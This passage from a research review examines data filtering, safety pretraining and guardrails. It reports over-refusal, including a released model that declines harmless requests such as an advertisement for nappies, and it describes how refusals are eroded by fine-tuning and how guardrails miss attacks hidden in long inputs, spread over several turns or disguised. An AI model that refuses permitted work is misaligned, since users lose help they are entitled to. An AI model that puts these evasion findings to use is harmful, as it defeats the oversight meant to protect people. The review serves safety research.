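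The result might differ under other conditions. All the models were dense, and none was fine-tuned into a chatbot. A larger sample of the web contains more duplicates, and recent crawls contain more AI-generated text than this one, which ends before 2023. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce, so their projection supports filtering for any model a developer could train today, though perhaps less of it than the DCLM pipeline applies.

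### What a quality classifier selects

Developers often assume that a quality classifier finds web pages that resemble the good writing it learned from. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. A perfect classifier would give document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

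where the two probabilities describe how common such documents are in the good set and on the web. Suppose that one kind of document makes up 10% of both. It is typical of the good set, but its score is only 0.5. A kind that makes up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the web scores 0.91. The classifier therefore prefers documents that are unlike the rest of the web, even if they are rare in the good set.

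The team trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected with various good sets and degrees of strictness. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on school science questions. But beyond a certain point it usually made the models worse at predicting the good set, and with two of the good sets they became worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text.

In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues built a good set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of the science questions correctly, while a model trained on the top 1% of web text, chosen by a classifier that used the good set as its reference, answered 53.8% correctly. The team concludes that these filters work mainly by removing bad text and advises developers against searching for a tiny "golden" subset.

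Every dataset in these experiments was large enough to avoid repetition, and the team found no clear link between the amount of compute and the best filtering strictness. This suggests that repetition causes much of the dependence on compute that Goyal and colleagues found.

### Clean tests and messy users

Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three collections cleaner than raw web text: C4, educational web pages and synthetic documents. In the notation used earlier, they compared $E(0, D)$ with $E(T, D)$, with clean text as the input. The matching rule predicts that training on filtered text will give lower loss. It did for small models and short training runs, but not for larger models with enough training.

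The dinner-party experiment gave the opposite result, probably because array cleaning kept every utterance, whereas even the mildest text filter removed about half of the data. Unfiltered text might have a larger advantage on messy user input because the two are more alike, but the team did not test this.

Nait Saada and colleagues come closer to a direct test of matching. They ask when a model trained on clean data has a lower loss on dirty data than a model trained on the dirty data itself:

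$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{clean}}, D_{\text{dirty}}) \leq \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{dirty}}, D_{\text{dirty}})$$

With unlimited data and perfect training, a model trained on clean data could at best tie with one trained on dirty data when both are tested on dirty data, because the model trained on dirty data would have the lowest possible loss there. Real training is imperfect, and clean data may be easier to learn from, so the model trained on clean data could do better in practice.

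To control how dirty the data was, the team scrambled the tokens of some documents and left the others intact. It trained models with different shares of scrambled documents and tested each model on all the mixtures. Models trained with a smaller share of scrambled documents than the test text mostly did better than models trained with the same share, unless they had trained on no scrambled documents at all. As in the speech experiments, a model seems to need some examples of the noise it will meet, but not necessarily in the same proportion. The team's projections suggest that the benefit of cleaner data shrinks as the amount of training data grows.

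This pattern did not hold for text sorted by a real quality classifier, where training on higher-scoring text did not reliably help with lower-scoring text. Models trained on text with middling scores did better on the bottom 30% than models trained on that bottom 30%, and better on the top 5% than models trained on that top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middling text may be more diverse. For a chatbot with all kinds of users, these results support a filter that removes the worst pages and keeps ordinary ones.

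Developers can also rewrite poor pages instead of dropping them, which is closer to denoising. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to paraphrase web pages from C4 in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They trained new models on equal amounts of original and rephrased text. They kept the originals because rephrasing removes typos and other errors, and they wanted the models to understand users who make them.

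Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on rephrased text, with and without the originals. Leaving out the originals made little consistent difference on well-written test questions, changing average scores by between −1.2 and +1.9 percentage points. But it made the models considerably worse at predicting text from several other sources, including forum discussions and old books. The researchers attribute this to special characters, formatting and styles that the rephrased text lacked. The matching rule predicts this result, since training on cleaned text alone did the most harm on uncleaned text.

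Later work supports mixing the two kinds of text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that training on synthetic text alone was worse than mixing it with original web text for every rewriting prompt tested. Replacing half of a high-quality training set with rephrased low-quality pages raised the average score by 1.17 points, so the pages a filter would have dropped contained something useful. Rephrasing also seems to be worth the compute it takes. In *RePro* (2025), a model trained with rephrased pages beat one that used the same total compute for more passes over the best original text.

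None of these studies tested the models on real user messages. Forum discussions are probably the nearest substitute, but they contain less of the hurried typing that Maini and colleagues had in mind. Filtering may harm users who write in dialect more than users who make typos. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that quality classifiers may remove good text in dialects and colloquial language. Misspellings appear on all kinds of web pages, so many survive filtering, but a classifier trained on formal prose could remove most pages written in a particular dialect.

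## Should harmful text be filtered out if users will still bring it?

Quality filters remove garbled or badly written text. Many developers also use safety filters, which remove hateful, sexual or dangerous text. Users will still bring such material to the deployed model. Some will ask for help with a crime, and others will paste in an abusive message and ask how to answer it. A safety filter therefore makes the training data less like the deployment data, and whether that is a defect depends on what the developer wants the filter to do.

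### Removing a capability and improving a response

A developer may want a model to be unable to do something, such as help with a biological weapon. The model should then fail on certain inputs, so the mismatch is the purpose of the filter. Let $E_{\text{forget}}$ be the model's error on the unwanted subject and $E_{\text{retain}}$ its error on everything else. The developer wants the training cleaner that solves

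$$\max_T E_{\text{forget}}(T, D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_{\text{retain}}(T, D) \leq E_{\text{retain}}(0, D) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the loss of other abilities that the developer will accept.

A developer may instead want a model to respond well when a conversation turns to something harmful, by declining, warning or helping safely. The model then needs a low error on harmful inputs, but the filter removes the training examples of those inputs.

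The distinction between covariate and conditional shift helps predict how different training texts will affect such responses. A language model learns to continue text, and on an extremist forum one hateful post usually follows another, whereas a chatbot should reply differently. Raw harmful text therefore contains the right input but pairs it with the wrong answer. Filtering removes the wrong answer but also leaves the model with no examples of that input. A refusal, or a passage that treats the subject responsibly, covers the input and supplies a good answer. Such text should therefore work better than either raw or filtered data, but raw data could work better or worse than filtered data.

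### Five versions of the training data

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested all three options on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team used the higher score. A language model then rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3. For example, it turned an online image gallery page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The team turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. It also turned those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong, and called these articles moral education.

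Every model then went through the same instruction training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards all of them refused nearly every harmful test request. The team next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on harmless material like this can weaken a model's refusals, and here it revealed large differences in the models' attack success rates, the share of harmful test requests that each model complies with.

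| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics | Average score on nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest documents only (score 0) | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

As predicted, rewritten documents and refusals did better than raw text, and raw text did somewhat better than filtered text. Maini and colleagues say moral education produced the largest gain, but it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rewritten documents. However, they added moral education last, when there was the least left to improve.

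The team also tried leaving harmful text in the training data and marking it. They inserted a warning token at random places in unsafe passages, so that the model learned to predict the token near such material. At deployment, a search procedure kept several possible continuations of a reply and repeatedly discarded the half most likely to lead to the token. This lowered the attack success rate to 8.4%, but the figure is not comparable with those in the table because part of the gain comes from the search, which is a change at deployment. Introducing the token only during fine-tuning gave a rate of about 30%.

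### Why the safest documents gave the worst result

According to Maini and colleagues, the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% occurred because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. Several other explanations are possible.

Filtering probably didn't reduce the total number of tokens the model was trained on. Several variants listed on locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, the group's page of released models, have 600 billion tokens in their names. The filtered model had fewer distinct documents, and may have repeated some of them more often. But most of the collection scored 0, and the two models' general test scores were almost identical, so any loss of useful data must have been small.

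The gap might also be partly chance, since two models trained on the same data with different random seeds will not behave identically. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), makes this less likely. It found that a model trained only on safe text was less safe than three others that had also trained on rewritten text and refusals. However, none of the three had trained on raw text, and all five researchers had also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, so this is not an independent repeat of the comparison.

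Another possibility is that the filtered model recognised harmful requests but lost its refusals more easily in later training. It refused nearly all harmful requests before the mathematics training, so it could tell which requests were harmful despite its lack of exposure. It had seen refusals only in a short final stage of training, and later training may easily overwrite a habit learned that way. This cannot be the whole explanation either, because in the follow-up the safe-only model was also the most likely to continue harmful prompts before any instruction training, when it had not yet learned to refuse.

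The filter may have removed good responses to harm along with the harm, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. The gallery page with the lynching postcard contained no hateful message or dangerous instructions. News reports, histories and safety warnings can also score above 0, and they show how people write responsibly about terrible things. One classifier that the team tested and rejected gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. To separate the two explanations, researchers could build two training sets from the safest documents, adding back only the warnings and histories to one and only the hateful or dangerous text to the other.

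Including the raw text lowered the attack success rate by only 5 points relative to the filtered set, while rewritten documents, refusals and moral education together lowered it by 23.8. A developer who wants good responses gains much more from training data that demonstrates them than from leaving in the harmful originals.

### Learning to recognise toxic text

The concern about filtering is older than *Safety Pretraining*. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models less likely to produce it but also worse at identifying it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that accuracy also fell on most kinds of question answering.

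Li and colleagues suggest a mechanism. A neural network represents features of its input, such as toxicity, as directions in the space of its internal activity. It usually has more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

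Entanglement matters when developers try to steer a model by shifting its activity away from toxicity. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless feature, each unit of steering also changes that feature by 0.8. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the average entanglement cannot be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{N - M}{(N - 1)M}}$$

The researchers trained tiny networks with 12 features and 4 dimensions, for which this minimum is 0.43. Common features averaged about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, but they approached that average as the researchers added examples of them. Filtering out toxic text might therefore leave a model with a poor representation of toxicity that is hard to adjust without side effects.

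To test this on real text, the team trained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each step.

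The more 4chan data a model was trained on, the better it detected toxic statements, and a moderate amount also improved general knowledge. The team then trained simple classifiers on the activity of each attention head, a small unit that selects which earlier words to use. These classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan data. That model also had more highly accurate heads, which matters more than the average because steering uses only the best ones.

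Without steering, models trained on more 4chan data wrote more toxic text. With steering applied to 30 heads, toxicity fell at first as the share of 4chan data rose, then increased again. The best share was therefore between 0% and 25%, and the researchers call 25% exaggerated and advise against it.

These results support the exposure explanation more directly than *Safety Pretraining* does, because the added text was raw abuse without commentary. But they concern the tone of a model's writing, and a model can help with a crime in polite language. The models with more 4chan also trained on more text overall, and that text came from an informal forum very different from C4. Adding the same amount of harmless forum chat would show how much of the benefit came from the toxicity. The experiment gives a developer who will not steer the finished model a reason to filter.

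### When to add examples of good responses

Sam and colleagues kept the rewritten documents, refusals and warning tokens from *Safety Pretraining* and varied when training on them began. Their models trained on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text. The safety data entered after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. These were the starting points that gave the safest models:

| Test | Ordinary replies | Search that avoids the warning token |
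|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

An early start gives the model longer to associate the warning token with harmful text, which would explain why it usually works better for the search. A linear classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more easily using the internal activity of models given an early start. The advantage of a later start for ordinary replies is harder to explain. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model learns safety lessons better once it has a stable grasp of language. Karafiát and colleagues found something similar in speech when they trained on varied data first and matched data last.

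Models that started on safety data later also trained on less of it, so the experiment changed quantity as well as timing. Quantity alone cannot explain the results, because the models that started at 0% had the most safety data but were not the safest in ordinary use. The differences between 20% and 60% were less consistent. A developer could reasonably choose 20%, which was among the best starting points for ordinary replies in every test that showed a difference between them.

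Starting early did not make the models refuse more harmless requests in ordinary use. With the search, it slightly increased such refusals, but the remaining replies were more helpful. General test scores were also slightly higher with an early start, averaging 37.2% with a start at 0% and 36.1% with safe text alone. Most of that gap came from one test of factual recall, on which the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. In *Safety Pretraining*, filtering had almost no effect on the same test, so it is unclear whether training only on safe text reduces a model's factual knowledge.

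Training on many refusals may have side effects that these tests missed. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. But *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that the released *Safety Pretraining* model refused innocent requests. It would not describe a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, or write an advertisement for nappies, because it avoided anything related to children's products. The paper proposes instead inserting short comments throughout the training text that assess whether the preceding passage is safe. Before any fine-tuning, this lowered the rate at which a model completed harmful prompts from 9.89% to 2.92%.

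### Removing knowledge of biological weapons

Filtering has had much better results when the aim is to remove a capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to keep them ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Refusals offer little protection in such models, because a few hundred more training steps often remove them.

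The team listed technical terms and dropped every document that contained two or more of them. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase with more scientific text. A milder version passed the flagged documents in the final phase to a classifier, which classified nearly half of them as harmless, so the word list alone discards a lot of ordinary science. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training. The team repeated a little of the filtered data so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

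The unfiltered model correctly answered about half of a set of multiple-choice questions on the subject, where guessing would get a quarter right. The filtered models scored close to guessing, with no visible loss of other abilities. They also relearned the subject slowly, remaining well below the unfiltered model even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. By that measure, they were more than ten times as resistant to relearning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

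### Filtering words within a document

Removing a whole document discards useful text when only a few words concern the unwanted subject. For example, an article about hydroponics may mention salmonella once, and a document filter either removes the whole article or keeps the mention. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that acts on individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

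They compared two versions of the filter. In one, the model still reads the medical tokens but never trains to predict them. In the other, a blank marker also replaces those tokens, so the model cannot read them either.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. If a filtered model trained with computation $C$ has the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with $C'$, the slowdown is

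$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}$$

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size, starting from the smallest model, which had 61 million parameters. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep, and had no noticeable effect on the others.

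A developer can also trade one aim against the other by making the filter stricter. Rathi and Radford tried removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model without medical knowledge should refuse medical questions instead of inventing answers. The toxicity experiments suggest that filtering would make such refusals harder to teach, but Rathi and Radford found that the effect depends on the type of filter. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, a model refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. After document filtering, a model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

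Rathi and Radford think their results differ from the toxicity results because the model has to recognise a different kind of text. Toxic text mostly consists of common words used in a hostile way, so a model needs examples to tell it from harmless text. Medical text is easy to detect because it is full of unfamiliar words that a filtered model has hardly trained on. Document filtering may make medical text harder to detect, because the documents it keeps still contain medical words.

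If this is right, a filtered model can recognise that a subject is missing without understanding it. A further test supports this, as the filtered models' internal activity distinguished medical from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, but was worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Developers could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to teach it to refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering those about another.

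Most harmful conversations also require a much more nuanced response than a refusal to discuss medicine. For example, someone who pastes in a threatening message needs a model that understands threats.

### When the prompt supplies what the filter removed

Filtering removes facts from a model but not its ability to understand text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing biology when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool retrieved it. A technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text helped prevent this. None of the defences they tried worked against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

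In 2025 the team played down this weakness, arguing that a person with the right documents could simply read them. O'Brien (2026), in a post on the forum LessWrong, now considers that a mistake. He can program, but he still benefits enormously from AI agents that run his experiments day and night. A capable model could likewise help someone who already has the relevant documents. He worries that his paper made filtering look too good, and argues that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe.

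Better models may also be able to produce harmful content with less information in the prompt. Li, Tang and colleagues argue that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something dangerous, which no filter on individual documents would prevent. Rathi and Radford suggest that very large models may learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. In their experiments, filtering worked better on larger models, but the largest was tiny by current standards.

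They also expect filtering to remain useful for models that run on a developer's own servers. A model that lacks background knowledge has to reason at length about a dangerous request, so a guardrail (a classifier that checks a deployed model's inputs or outputs) has more text from which to detect the problem.

Filters make mistakes too. The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding a few more errors made filtering much less effective. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, every model produced some unsafe images, even when its training set contained no images that the filter had labelled unsafe. Fine-tuning those generators on only safe images made unsafe output more common, much as fine-tuning on mathematics problems weakened refusals in *Safety Pretraining*.

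### Filtering by developers in 2026

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers include some basic filtering in their safety work. Public accounts rarely give enough detail to judge the filtering. O'Brien says Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has announced that it filtered training data, but he finds the results on the company's own benchmarks weak.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company removed sexual material and personal data from the pretraining text and plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm. Beam evidently still has a lot of biological knowledge that could be put to dangerous use. It answered 52% of the questions correctly on a text-only test of practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Reflection AI nevertheless rates the added biological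 risk as limited, because comparable open models have similar abilities.

The company relied on later training to shape Beam's responses to harmful requests. Safety tasks made up 5% of the reinforcement learning stage and contained five harmful requests for every harmless one, so about 4% of all tasks in that stage were harmful requests. This stage increased refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but reduced compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. In a final stage, the company merged the safety-trained model with a more capable one, which reversed about half of the increase in refusals and most of the drop in compliance. In the company's own tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

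## Are deployment guardrails trained on the inputs they will meet?

A guardrail is itself a trained model, and its training data may differ from the inputs it has to classify. It also cleans the deployment data of the model behind it by filtering the inputs that model receives. Developers have mostly trained guardrails on single short messages, but users now paste in whole documents, hold long conversations and hand tasks to agents.

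### Social media posts and chatbot requests

In an early test, tools that moderate online comments missed most toxic requests to a chatbot. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 requests that people had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and about 7% were toxic. At its recommended setting, the moderation tool Perspective caught only 2.7% of the toxic requests in the test, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7%. People on social media mostly state their views, but chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can look friendly.

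To isolate the effect of training data, the team trained the same small language model on several collections. They scored it with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that really are toxic) and recall $R$ (the share of toxic items that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

In this case, training on data that resembled the deployment inputs worked better than training on more varied data. F1 was 28.4% after training on Jigsaw, an older toxicity dataset, 42.7% after training on six older datasets combined, and 72.1% after training on chatbot requests. Training on only one of the six, ConvAbuse, which comes from conversations with AI systems, gave a higher score (51.6%) than training on all six.

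### Probes on Gemini's internal activity

Running a second language model as a guardrail on every request takes a lot of compute. A lighter option is an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the internal states of the model it protects. The model already computes those states when it processes a request, so the probe adds very little computation. Gong and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to detect background sounds from Whisper's internal states.

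Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work, at Google DeepMind, used Gemini 2.5 Flash and informed the probes that Google has since deployed. The researchers kept several types of input out of the training data to find out how the probes would handle them:

| | In training and test | Only in test |
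|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Short everyday prompts; security questions, in one message or several | Long coding prompts |
| Attacks | Short requests; conversations that turn harmful over several messages | Long prompts; known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards); requests disguised by another language model |

The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, a short harmful request came before, within or after a large amount of code.

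The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. If $x_j$ is the model's internal state at token $j$ of $n$, and $w$ is a list of learned weights, then

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average score above zero. If the prompt has 20 other tokens, its average is 2 and the probe flags it. If the same request is in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is about −0.99 and the probe misses it. The highest token score is 5 in both cases, so a probe that used it instead of the average would flag both prompts.

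The maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the probe would wrongly flag 0.01% of harmless prompts with 100 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

The probe that the team selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest of these averages. These are some of the results, in per cent:

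| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 6.2 |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.5 |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 2.4 |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| Highest single-token scores | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 21.9 |
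| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 2.0 |

The weighted error covers all the test sets and counts false alarms on everyday prompts much more heavily than missed attacks, because attacks are rare in real traffic.

The second and third rows are a direct test of matching. The probe with learned weights missed 10.0% of short attacks but 87.9% of long ones. Adding long prompts to its training data cut the miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive because the internal states for such long prompts do not fit in the chips' memory. The selected probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts. When developers know how deployment inputs will differ, they can sometimes choose a classifier that the difference hardly affects, which is cheaper than collecting matched data.

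The 44% false-alarm rate may partly reflect another mismatch. The team set every probe's threshold using short prompts, and the highest score in a text tends to rise with its length. A threshold set on long prompts would probably cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

Even with a better design, the selected probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks and 42.5% of disguised requests. The training data contained 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. Their evidence is stronger for the design, because their main comparison varies it widely but changes the training data only by adding long prompts. The comparison cannot show how much another thousand multi-turn attacks would help.

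The team also used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. This arrangement works only if the probe's scores are uncertain on the inputs it would get wrong, because an unfamiliar attack that gets a confidently low score is never sent to Gemini.

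### Harmful passages in long documents

Guardrails that are language models also miss more harmful content when inputs are long. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrail configurations. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of harmful inputs that the guardrails caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while their accuracy on safe inputs fell by only 1.3 points. The drop in harmful inputs caught varied widely between guardrails. WildGuard's share fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%.

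A longer input dilutes the harmful passage, but length could also cause problems of its own. To separate the two effects, the researchers filled some inputs with repeated copies of the harmful passage. As the inputs grew longer, the detection rate fell from 85.4% to 67.5% with this filler and from 76.0% to 25.1% with harmless filler. By this comparison, dilution causes about two thirds of the loss. Measurements inside six guardrails support this. At the point where each guardrail classifies the input, attention on the harmful passage was three to five times lower in the longest inputs than in the shortest.

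The researchers' most effective remedy was to split a long input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, check each one and flag the whole input if any chunk looked harmful. On the longest inputs, this raised the six guardrails' average F1 from 40.2 to 79.4. Chunking leaves the training data unchanged and makes the deployment inputs more like it. It requires extra computation, and one guardrail that already performed fairly well on long inputs did not improve overall. Chunking also cannot catch a request whose parts are harmful only in combination.

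*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) compares matched and mixed data more directly. kNNGuard has no training stage. It stores a language model's internal activity for 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples, then classifies a new input by a vote among the 13 most similar examples. The stored examples serve as training data and are easy to replace.

Ronchetti measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden input gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen allowed one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tests covered harmful content and answers that a source document does not support. These are averages over two language models, for the part of kNNGuard that uses internal activity:

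| Stored examples | Harmful content, 257–1,000 tokens | Harmful content, over 1,000 tokens | Unsupported answers, 257–1,000 tokens | Unsupported answers, over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.682 | 0.554 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Half short, half long | 0.716 | 0.672 | **0.853** | 0.570 |
| Long | 0.782 | 0.722 | 0.649 | **0.607** |
| Long, with scores taken every 256 tokens | **0.808** | **0.828** | 0.632 | 0.562 |

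For harmful content, long examples worked better than a mix of long and short ones, which worked better than short ones alone. The mix also slightly reduced accuracy on short prompts. kNNGuard rescales its internal measurements using the average and spread of all its stored examples, and when long and short examples are pooled, a single average suits neither. The earlier linear model had the same problem because it used one slope for every noise level.

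The advantage of matching was smaller in the complete system, which also uses a separate model to compare the text itself. On harmful content over 1,000 tokens, the complete system scored 0.886 with long examples and 0.876 with mixed ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

The mixture clearly won on unsupported answers of medium length. Ronchetti points out that many of these inputs fall between the lengths of the short and long examples. Subject matter may also have contributed, since training data that matches inputs in length can still differ from them in other ways. The short examples came from one collection of questions and the long ones from two others, including one on medical research, so the mixture covered more subjects as well as more lengths.

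### Conversations and records of agents

Someone can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent, or move gradually from an acceptable subject to a forbidden one. A guardrail that checks each message separately may then approve all of them. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested guardrails that receive the whole conversation. On artificial conversations, Llama Guard 3-1B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B both had an AUROC of about 1. On attacks written by people, Llama Guard's score fell to 0.695, but Qwen3Guard, the smaller model, stayed at 0.997. The researchers' classifier, which tracks how a conversation changes, scored 0.919 after training only on artificial conversations. The harmful and harmless conversations in the human-written test came from different collections, so the higher scores may partly reflect other differences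 between them.

The researchers also found that in CoSafe, an existing dataset of conversations, every gradual attack has three user messages and every direct attack has one. A classifier could therefore tell them apart perfectly by counting messages. A guardrail trained on such data might fail on real traffic even if the attacks were realistic.

A guardrail that copes with conversations may still fail on records of agents' actions. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested the same small Qwen3Guard on records of the steps agents took and the tools they used. Its F1 was 9.8 on these records and 85.2 on one standard test of ordinary prompts. The team then took 1,000 cases from publicly available safety datasets and used a language model to rewrite them as conversations, records of one agent and records of several agents. Training on these versions and the original prompts and responses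 raised the F1 on agent records to 66.4, while the average F1 across eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35.

Ordinary training on the same data reached only 46.7. Most of the remaining gain came from an extra training objective that makes the guardrail represent different versions of one case in similar ways. As with the Gemini probes, the result depended on the method as well as the data. The varied data partly matched the test because it included artificial agent records. Removing those records hurt performance more than removing the simpler formats.

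Specialised guardrails can still do better in their speciality. PolicyGuard-4B scored 87.6 on a test of detecting whether agents break stated rules, compared with 64.8 for the guardrail trained on five formats. But PolicyGuard-4B scored 7.1 on the general agent records.

Unfamiliar formats also make a guardrail's confidence unreliable, which matters when that confidence determines which inputs are passed to a classifier that uses more compute. Each public guardrail that Pham and colleagues tested had an average gap of more than 30 points between confidence and accuracy on at least one unfamiliar type of input. Their training method, which penalises overconfidence, reduced the gap on agent records from 49.2 points to 7.9.

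A developer can also convert conversations into a simpler format before both training and deployment. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, kept only the user's messages and arranged them as a list, which cut the input from about 3,100 tokens to fewer than 300. These are the percentages of attacks that three guardrails caught when the same format was used throughout:

| Format | Llama Guard | Nemotron | Qwen3Guard |
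|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 75.1 | 99.0 | 54.9 |
| List with hyphens | 24.1 | 67.6 | 93.8 |
| Numbered list | 24.5 | 87.8 | 33.6 |
| Messages laid out as computer code | 17.2 | 82.9 | 30.6 |

The results range from 17% to 99% even though every row is matched. Matching cannot restore what the conversion removed, such as replies in which the chatbot had begun to comply. It also doesn't explain why replacing hyphens with numbers lowered Qwen3Guard's score by 60 points. The 93.8% figure is somewhat suspect because it came from different random seeds than the other results. The main test's results also don't include a false-alarm rate, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%. When Kim trained Qwen3Guard on all three list formats together, it caught only 31.4% of attacks in the hyphenated format.

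### The guardrail as a cleaner for the model behind it

Consider now the chatbot that the guardrail protects. The safety filter on its training data is the training cleaner $T$, and the guardrail is the deployment cleaner $D$. The speech rule says to clean training data as strongly as deployment data and no more strongly. Applied to a chatbot that should respond well to whatever it receives, the rule gives these predictions:

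| | Weak guardrail | Strong guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training filter | Matched: harmful requests reach the model, and it has trained on related text | The model does better than with a weak guardrail, but a stronger filter would improve it further |
| Strong training filter | The worst case: harmful requests reach a model that has trained on nothing like them | Matched: the best case, because few harmful requests reach the model |

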